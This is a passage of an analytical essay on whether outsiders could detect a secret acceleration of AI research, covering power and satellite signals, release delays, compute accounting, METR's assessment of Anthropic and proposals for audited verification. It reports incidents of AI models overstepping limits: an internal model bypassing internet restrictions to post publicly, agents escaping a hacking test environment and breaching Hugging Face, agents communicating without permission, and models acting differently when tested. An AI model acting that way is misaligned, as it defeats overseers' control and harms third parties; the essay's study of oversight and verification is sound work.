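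Forethought thinks real AI research is probably on the accelerating side of this line. The best data come from image recognition, where software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Anything above 1 means acceleration, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. The calculation measured effort by the number of researchers, so the true figure is lower if some of the gain came from their growing supply of chips. Epoch makes a similar objection to estimates of this kind.

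Forethought acknowledges that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new model can take months. It replies that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run experiments faster and faster. That works if small or short experiments remain informative, but the evidence on scale casts doubt on this.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports more cautious estimates from five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, interviewed in March 2024. They imagined every employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labor by 900. They estimated that progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said their company already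 had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

The sample was only five people from the interviewers' own networks. The scenario was also generous, since it assumed that the companies' compute would keep growing at its usual rate and that extra chips would be available to run the AI workers. On the other hand, several of the researchers thought AI could get much more out of each experiment by catching subtle mistakes and stopping unpromising runs early.

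### Two simple models of 100 times more labor

In one simple model, labor and compute count equally and each can partly replace the other:

rate of progress = √(labor × compute)

If a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labor and no more chips, progress becomes √100, or 10, times as fast.

Suppose experiments take a fixed time that no amount of labor can shorten, and researchers spend five weeks of a ten-week project working and five waiting for experiments to finish. With 100 times as much labor, the five weeks of work shrink to about eight hours, but the wait is still five weeks. The project takes 5.05 weeks, so it goes 1.98 times as fast, and even unlimited labor could not quite double the speed.

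The 10-fold and 2-fold estimates differ only because of their assumptions. For the 900-fold increase discussed in the interviews, the square-root model gives 30-fold and the waiting model just under 2-fold, so the researchers' range of 2 to 20 lies between the two. The waiting model underestimates the speed-up if better planning can eliminate some experiments. If AI researchers could do without half of them, the project would take about two and a half weeks, a speed-up of nearly 4-fold. The square-root model probably overestimates the speed-up for very large increases, because at some point more ideas are no use without chips to test them on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that nobody has publicly established how tight this limit is.

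But even under the waiting model, a laboratory can almost double its pace in the data center it already has. A shortage of compute limits how large an invisible acceleration can become, but doesn't make a smaller one visible.

A laboratory that wanted to go further would need more chips. In the square-root model, doubling the pace again takes four times the compute. The laboratory could divert some chips from serving customers, although OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest that this would not have added much at the time. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and moved the whole $1.8 billion to R&D, its R&D compute would have risen by 36% and its pace, in the same model, by 17%. To go beyond that, it would have had to rent or build data centers, which Epoch's analysts could have photographed.

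### What a power meter could add

A satellite image shows how much power a site could use. A meter on the power line shows how the load changes second by second, which might reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.

When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then exchange results at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. Consider a hypothetical site with 50,000 chips that draws 50 megawatts, where each chip's power drops by a third when it pauses. If all the chips pause at once, the site's load falls by about 17 megawatts. If the chips instead serve customers from 6,250 separate servers that pause at unrelated times, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically varies by only about 0.2 megawatts.

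In this idealized case, a meter could easily distinguish one very large training run from customer traffic, but it would do worse with experiments. A hundred independent experiments on 500 chips each would make the load vary by about 1.7 megawatts, and thousands of smaller ones would look much like customer traffic. So the meter would work best on final training runs, which accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

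Post-training further blurs the difference between training and serving customers, because a model that learns by attempting problems spends much of its training time generating answers. The owner could also smooth the power draw with batteries, or keep the chips busy with useless calculations during pauses.

AI systems that do research inside the laboratory would be even harder to recognize. Running a model as an automated researcher takes the same kind of calculation as running it for a customer who wants help with a program, often on the same chips. The timing might differ, because customers in one region use a service less at night, while automated researchers can work around the clock. A load that stopped dipping at night could therefore be a clue, but it could also mean that the company had found customers in Asia or had started to run experiments at night when chips were free.

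Automated research may also use little power. If a training cluster can run 200,000 copies of a model, as Forethought's estimate allows, 5,000 automated researchers would use 2.5% of it. They would need more if each had to think for a long time to match a good human researcher, as Forethought warns the earliest ones might. They would not have to run at the main site. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, and that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

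## What leaks out of AI laboratories by other routes, 2024–2026

A laboratory that speeds up its research without new buildings still has customers, employees, investors and rivals, any of whom may notice signs of the change. A released model is the easiest trace to study because anyone can test what it does. A release is therefore good evidence that a capability exists, but weaker evidence of how fast research is moving, because the company chooses the release date.

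### How long companies hold models back

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives some examples of the delay. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model only a month after it began using the model internally.

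The delays at OpenAI in 2026 are harder to measure. On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reported results from an internal version of its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra came out in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A different OpenAI model solved a famous mathematical problem on 5 September and was still not public when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared on 29 November.

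| Model | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known version | Public release | About 10 months |
| Mythos | Start of internal use | Published test results | About 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | First published results | Public release | About 1 month |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First major proof | Still unreleased | At least 12 weeks |

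These gaps begin and end at different events, so they do not show a trend. The one-month gap for Astra is a minimum, because OpenAI's staff must have had the model before they published its results.

Buck and Anders also tried to estimate how much more an employee knows than a well-connected outsider. They guess that working at a leading company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and employees they asked informally gave similar answers. They expect the advantage to shrink while companies compete closely, and to grow if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer has to release its best model. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

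The same delay between building a model and releasing it hides more when progress speeds up. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index. If a company improves at that rate and holds each model for four months before releasing it, its internal model is about 8 points ahead of its public one. If its research doubles in speed, the lead grows to about 16 points.

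For the first four months, outsiders would see only models from before the change. The statistical test that Ho and colleagues tried on simulated data would then need another two or three months of scores to detect the change. By then the laboratory would have made as much progress as it used to make in 12 to 14 months.

People can also overlook progress in public models. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) describes how many news sites ignored OpenAI's o3 model when the company announced it in December 2024, while several ran headlines about a slowdown. Few chatbot users repair software, so most may not have noticed that the best score on a test of software repair had risen from 4.4% to about 72% over the previous year.

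### What prices show

On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol. It advertised "near-Astra intelligence" at one fifth of Astra's price per token, the small piece of text by which companies charge. If prices followed computing costs, this would mean that inference had become five times as efficient within a month. But OpenAI may have trained Sol on Astra's answers, a form of catch-up, or charged a larger margin on Astra.

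Other prices rose. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares OpenAI's old models with their recommended replacements. GPT-5 mini's replacement costs $1.00 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5.00 per million output tokens, up from $2.00. It is also a better model, so the higher price does not mean that efficiency fell. An outsider can learn from a price list what is for sale, but very little about how fast the company's research is moving without also knowing its costs.

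### Subtracting customers from capacity

Revenue is more useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much computing customers use. An analyst could subtract that from the capacity of the company's known data centers:

computing left for research = known capacity − customer use

Suppose satellite images and permits put a company's capacity at 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts, and its customers use 0.2 to 0.6. The remainder is then between 0.2 gigawatts (0.8 − 0.6) and 1.0 (1.2 − 0.2). The analyst knows the capacity to within 20%, but knows the remainder, 0.6 gigawatts, only to within two thirds. Even if the two errors are unrelated and partly cancel, the likely range is still about 0.3 to 0.9. AFOAT-1 had the same problem when it subtracted American krypton-85 from the total in the atmosphere.

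Customer use is the harder of the two numbers to find. The analyst can divide revenue by price to estimate how many tokens the company sold, but free users also use chips. She also needs to know how much power each token takes, which depends on the model's size and how efficiently it runs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay that suggests a version of this test, says in a footnote that it would be very hard for the public to carry out.

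The test also fails in the case that matters most, when a company secretly finds a way to serve its customers with half the chips. Serving them then takes 0.2 gigawatts instead of 0.4, and the real remainder rises from 0.6 to 0.8. An analyst who doesn't know about the improvement will still calculate 0.6.

Repeating the calculation every year would help a little, because constant errors would not affect the trend. A growing remainder would suggest that the company was putting more computing into research. Audited compute reports could narrow both ranges. However, the remainder would still combine final training runs, experiments, automated researchers and idle chips. Even an exact figure would not give the yield per chip. If Laboratories A and B each had exactly 0.6 gigawatts for research, and over a year A's algorithms improved 3-fold and B's 12-fold, B would end the year with four times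 A's effective compute.

### Staff, papers and rumours

A laboratory that automates its research might hire fewer junior researchers, or it might hire more people to direct the AI systems. It might also cut jobs simply to save money. Even a good count of hires and departures would therefore be ambiguous, and no systematic public count seems to exist for the leading laboratories.

A fall in publishing reveals a little more about purpose, since people usually keep quiet about work they consider valuable. But an outsider cannot tell from missing papers how well the work is going, just as Flyorov could not tell from his physics journals. According to Buck and Anders, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI also kept quiet at first about how it trained models to reason, although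 Buck and Anders have heard that it wrongly assumed its rivals already knew.

Buck and Anders doubt that companies have many important secrets of this kind today, because open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. But they add that developers probably trained those models partly on closed models' answers, so the open models' algorithms may be further behind than their test scores suggest.

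Rumours can spread much faster than papers. On 15 August 2026 two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had a breakthrough in work related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that by 1 September OpenAI had heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that carry a million-dollar prize each. In the version that reached Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". So within 17 days a rival knew that there was a result, but apparently had only a vague idea of what it was.

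Company leaders also comment directly on the pace of AI progress. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an Amazon conference that it had accelerated in 2026 and would accelerate again in 2027, as ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports. He gave no figures, and he was there to promote his company's products.

### Unreleased models that became visible

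Outsiders saw the work of unreleased OpenAI models three times in 2026. In two of these cases, OpenAI had not intended it.

The first involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI gave the task to an internal model and told it to post its results only on the company's messaging system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model instead followed the contest's instructions, got around the restrictions on its internet access and submitted its solution on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the model's improvement. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, which an outside company was testing on the same task.

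In this case, an algorithmic improvement itself leaked, and outsiders could measure its effect. They could also tell that a model inside OpenAI could do at least some AI research. But one improvement does not show how often such models find improvements, and a trick that works on a small model may not help a large one. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents, then restored limited access with new safeguards.

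In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to a group of autonomous AI agents. The company had records of more than 17,000 actions by the agents but did not know which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model that had none.

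Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The company had been testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents had broken out of the test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that on 20 July its staff linked the activity to these tests, and the company announced it the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

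Like the dust on the filters in 1949, the traces had reached outsiders. They showed that somebody had very capable agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the model. Chemists in 1949 could tell from the dust what kind of bomb had exploded. Even inside OpenAI the signs had been easy to miss. In late May one team had seen agents communicating without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

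The only hint of algorithmic progress in the case comes from OpenAI's statements rather than from the intrusion. In July OpenAI (2026) described the internal model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. In August it called the two comparable in scale. This suggests that better training, rather than a larger size, made the internal model more capable. However, "scale" may refer only to model size, and OpenAI could have used more compute to train the internal model. We also can't calculate a rate of progress without dates for both models.

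The outside investigation could not fill that gap because OpenAI asked METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. OpenAI has since tightened its test environments, so outsiders may see fewer such accidents. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could not keep the debris of an atmospheric test from drifting abroad.

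### The mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI deliberately published its model's mathematics. It had set an unreleased model to work on the Millennium problems, partly because of the rumours about them. About 88 hours later, on 5 September, the model's agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by the same model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

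About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within two days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers after experts found a significant error, and it later corrected others, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. The results are good evidence of a remarkable capability, even if some of the proofs turn out to be wrong.

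The work would not have stood out in satellite imagery. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If all 4,000 attempts took that long, the total would equal 12,000 subscribers each using the service for an hour. The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more, taking a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

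OpenAI's releases over the year look like a steep acceleration:

- In February, an internal model attempted ten research-level problems, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes.
- In May, an unreleased model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.
- In August, the internal version of Astra supplied ten results.
- In October, the newest model supplied 372 families of them.

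OpenAI said in September that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That count depends on how many problems the company chose to try and how much computing it used, as well as on how good the model was. The claim also covers only one model. To measure pace, an outsider would need to know how long the company took to get from each model to the next, and how each did on the same problems.

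Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI did so and tested later models on the same problems, outsiders could track the success rate over time. They would still have to work out how much of any improvement came from extra computing.

The company can also demonstrate a result while withholding the explanation. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. By 10 November a committee of five outside physicists had accepted the result and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written proof remained private and that nobody had explained why.

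### Could an intelligence explosion stay secret?

OpenAI was eager to show what its model could do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers what would happen if a company preferred to keep its progress secret. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in nearly every field. The essay calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

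It first argues that companies want users today, but a company with automated researchers might gain more by using them itself than by selling access. The company might also fear that rivals would race harder if they knew, or that its government would stop the work or take it over. A government that saw a military advantage might insist on secrecy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that foreign states might steal models that companies keep to themselves.

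The essay then considers several reasons secrecy might fail. One is that a company needs money from investors, who like to see user numbers grow. The essay gives a rough estimate of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, within a possible range of $70 million to $2 trillion. It argues that private investors have funded projects of similar size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and that a company could still earn money from its older models. But Gorgon's investors knew what they were funding. A company seeking tens of billions would have to tell at least some investors why it needed the money, and any of them might leak the information.

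Another difficulty is that a company may need to learn from how large numbers of people use its latest model. The essay predicts that by then companies will care less about consumers and sell them weaker models. It does not explain how a company would replace what it had learned from them, so this objection depends on an open technical question.

Employees might also talk, especially if hundreds of them knew. The essay argues that fewer people would need to know, because AI systems would do much of the work. It adds that after years of exaggerated claims about AI, the public probably wouldn't believe an employee who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun. A reader replied that logs of the model's work or internal papers would be much more convincing. This seems right, and an employee with that evidence could describe the pace of research directly, much as defectors revealed the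 size of the Soviet biological weapons program.

Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out about a secret project anyway, which would give a government less reason to hide it. The essay accepts this objection as reasonable but does not answer it in detail. But an agency that found out might not tell anyone else. American, British and French officials knew about the Iranian plant at Fordow for some time before they publicly disclosed it.

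The essay also considers the buildings and the power they need, but points out that most of the construction would come before the explosion.

One reader thought the evidence so far was against secrecy, and that competition would make it hard for any company to gain much from a hidden lead. Events in 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after the model finished it. But the explosion described in the essay may last only a few months. If the company held its models back for four months, and outsiders needed two or three more to notice the change in the models' scores, the explosion could be over before anyone outside had measured it.

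## Company disclosures and proposals to verify computing use, 2025–2026

An AI company can log every job on its chips and has test scores for models that nobody outside has seen, so it doesn't have to infer its own pace from prices and power lines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

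Several companies published such evidence in 2026, but the figures are easy to confuse. Some describe what the chips are used for, some describe how much of the research AI systems do, and some describe how fast the models improve.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a figure of 26% for August. In February it had been under 1%. People still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so outsiders have to trust both the company's records and Claude's judgement of them.

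Even an accurate index would measure automation rather than pace. If AI systems did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% of the original time, which is only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic's figures on working hours have a similar limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents together worked more hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents an employee directed worked six times as many hours as the employee, but they spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something.

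OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human help. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

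In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, which left room for a smaller speed-up. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in that card and about 1.7-fold in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. Until November, outsiders had no independent figures to compare with these.

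### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

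METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

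METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but even an exact count of its training chips would not have shown the acceleration.

Much of the change was also not visible in the released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, one could argue from the released models alone that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the unreleased models also explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 on the Haiku card.

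METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. This is the least certain part of the assessment. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. (A shortage of chips for experiments could explain part of the gap.)

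The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. If he is right, companies will often have the most reason to withhold the most useful evidence about acceleration.

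### A threshold at a factor of two

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that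 the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but says that the models might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about the company's direction.

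METR's central estimates are also close to the company's threshold. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. At that share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to double it, which is well within METR's range. People who accept the same data can therefore disagree about whether the company has crossed its threshold.

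### Other measures that companies could publish

One assessment of one company can't show a trend. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track over time. They include tests of how well AI does research tasks, surveys of staff, the time researchers spend on different activities, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. Several concern oversight, such as the share of AI-written code found to have defects.

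Only one of the 14 directly measures algorithmic efficiency, in both training and running a model. A company could calculate this itself, so outsiders would not have to estimate it from many laboratories' models, but the company might need to train additional models.

Most of the other measures are indirect. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting compute as a share of all research spending. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, the share is 75%. If compute spending rises to $9 billion and staff costs stay the same, the share is 90%. The increase may reflect AI systems taking over work that people used to do, but it may also reflect a larger training run or more expensive chips. They accept that no single measure is enough and recommend using several together.

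| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing by activity | Use of chips | About 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs |
| Share of research that AI leads | Extent of automation | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Extent of automation | About 12-fold at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| Growth in benchmark scores | Rate of progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic |
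| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Rate of progress | 3-fold to 60-fold in published estimates |

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the distribution of their computing, among other things, to governments in confidence. They also suggest that governments might publish only industry-wide totals.

In late November, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A regular series of these figures would measure progress, but perplexity also falls when a company uses more compute. It also leaves out post-training,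 which produced much of GPT-5's improvement.

More data may not end the argument over how far acceleration could go. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, recommends collecting more indicators because the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. But it warns that people may interpret new evidence differently, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's experience fits this warning. Even with access to the redacted evidence, its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what some of it meant. The assessment did change some minds. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

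### Audited disclosures of computing use

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computing, publish a summary every two weeks and have an independent auditor check it.

Each entry in the log would record how many chip-hours a job used, what kind of chip it ran on, when it ran and who started it. For research jobs, the company would also keep the code and data, and note whether an AI agent had launched the job. An auditor could use the log to estimate how much of the company's experimental work AI systems had started, which would track automation more closely than total chip-hours.

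The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result and a second version in which the company has deliberately slowed its research.

| Use | Ordinary company | Slowed company |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
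| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Deciding what counts as capabilities research is hard. Dean and Larsen would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) raises the same problem for rules that apply above a certain cost or amount of compute, and proposes seven principles for deciding what to count without making the totals easy to manipulate.

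To discourage mislabelling, the company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as other research, picked at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. If 10% of that compute belonged under capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

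Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of their scheme is too easy to evade. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. Nobody has run the scheme, so this figure is a forecast. In the version on their organisation's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

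An error of 6% would still be much smaller than the error from estimating research computing by subtracting customers' use from total capacity. For the company in the earlier example, which has about 1 gigawatt of computing, subtraction gave a range of 0.2 to 1.0 gigawatts for research. If the 6% refers to all of the company's computing, an audited disclosure would narrow that range to 0.54–0.66 gigawatts.

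The same error matters more when a company is supposed to stay below a limit. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing. They estimate that a cap beginning in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed. At a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the difference would be 30,000. About half of the published innovations that Barnett studied had needed no more than eight H100-equivalents.

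Even an accurate disclosure would leave out how much the company learned from its experiments.

### Checking the work inside a known data center

Dean and Larsen's auditor would work with a company's own records. Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's records, so several groups are developing ways to check the machines directly.

The location of chips is the easiest thing to check, though it doesn't show what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, the chips could help prove their location by answering a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away.

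*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design for workload verification, which would let inspectors check that computers are doing the work their owner declared. Taps on the network cables would record the data moving to and from the servers. A separate, closely guarded set of computers would then repeat some of the recorded work and report whether the results matched the declaration, without revealing the model or the data. The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually replace the repeated calculations.

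Opinions differ on how close verification of computing use is to working. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify today or in the near future. The amount is much easier to check than the allocation, for which most of the technology is still experimental. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a field that began in 2020 and is now developing basic components and pilot systems. Amodo builds this technology, so it has little reason to understate the progress. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (August 2026) describes the people working on it as a small group of engineers. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to speed up the work,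 although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

A company might prove, in one of Amodo's examples, that its chips are only running models (inference), not training them. This would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but it would not rule out acceleration. Automated researchers also work by inference, so a data center full of them could pass the test.

### Checks on research itself

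Aaron Scher of MIRI looks for ways to monitor research as well as chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, he lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce a treaty against certain kinds of AI research. Some are already used in other fields, such as searches, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator, for instance, pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

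Other proposals are specific to AI. Companies could have an AI system read all their code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not have to see the rest. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run and look for undeclared methods. If a secret project found a better method on a small hidden cluster, it would probably want to use that method on a large, monitored one, where inspectors might discover it. Inspectors' swipe samples can similarly pick up traces of undeclared enrichment at a declared site, although an algorithm leaves a trace only where somebody uses it.

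Scher also suggests testing a company's models for capability gains that its declared work can't explain. Under a treaty that froze both chips and research, any improvement in a model would mean that someone had broken one of the freezes. Without a freeze the test is much weaker, because inspectors would need to know how much improvement to expect, and researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from its compute, data and algorithms. Some models also detect when people are testing them and may behave differently. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. Inspectors would also need access to the model to run the test.

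Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs because it needs few chips and little else that leaves physical traces. For now it also needs experts. He estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would need only chips and a capable model.

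He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find hidden projects. He thinks the best way to monitor known companies is through automated reviews of code and model use. Governments could start using informants and interviews soon, but checks on how chips are used would first need considerable research. He acknowledges that the same tools could help a government spy on legitimate researchers or political opponents.

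### Evaluators inside the companies

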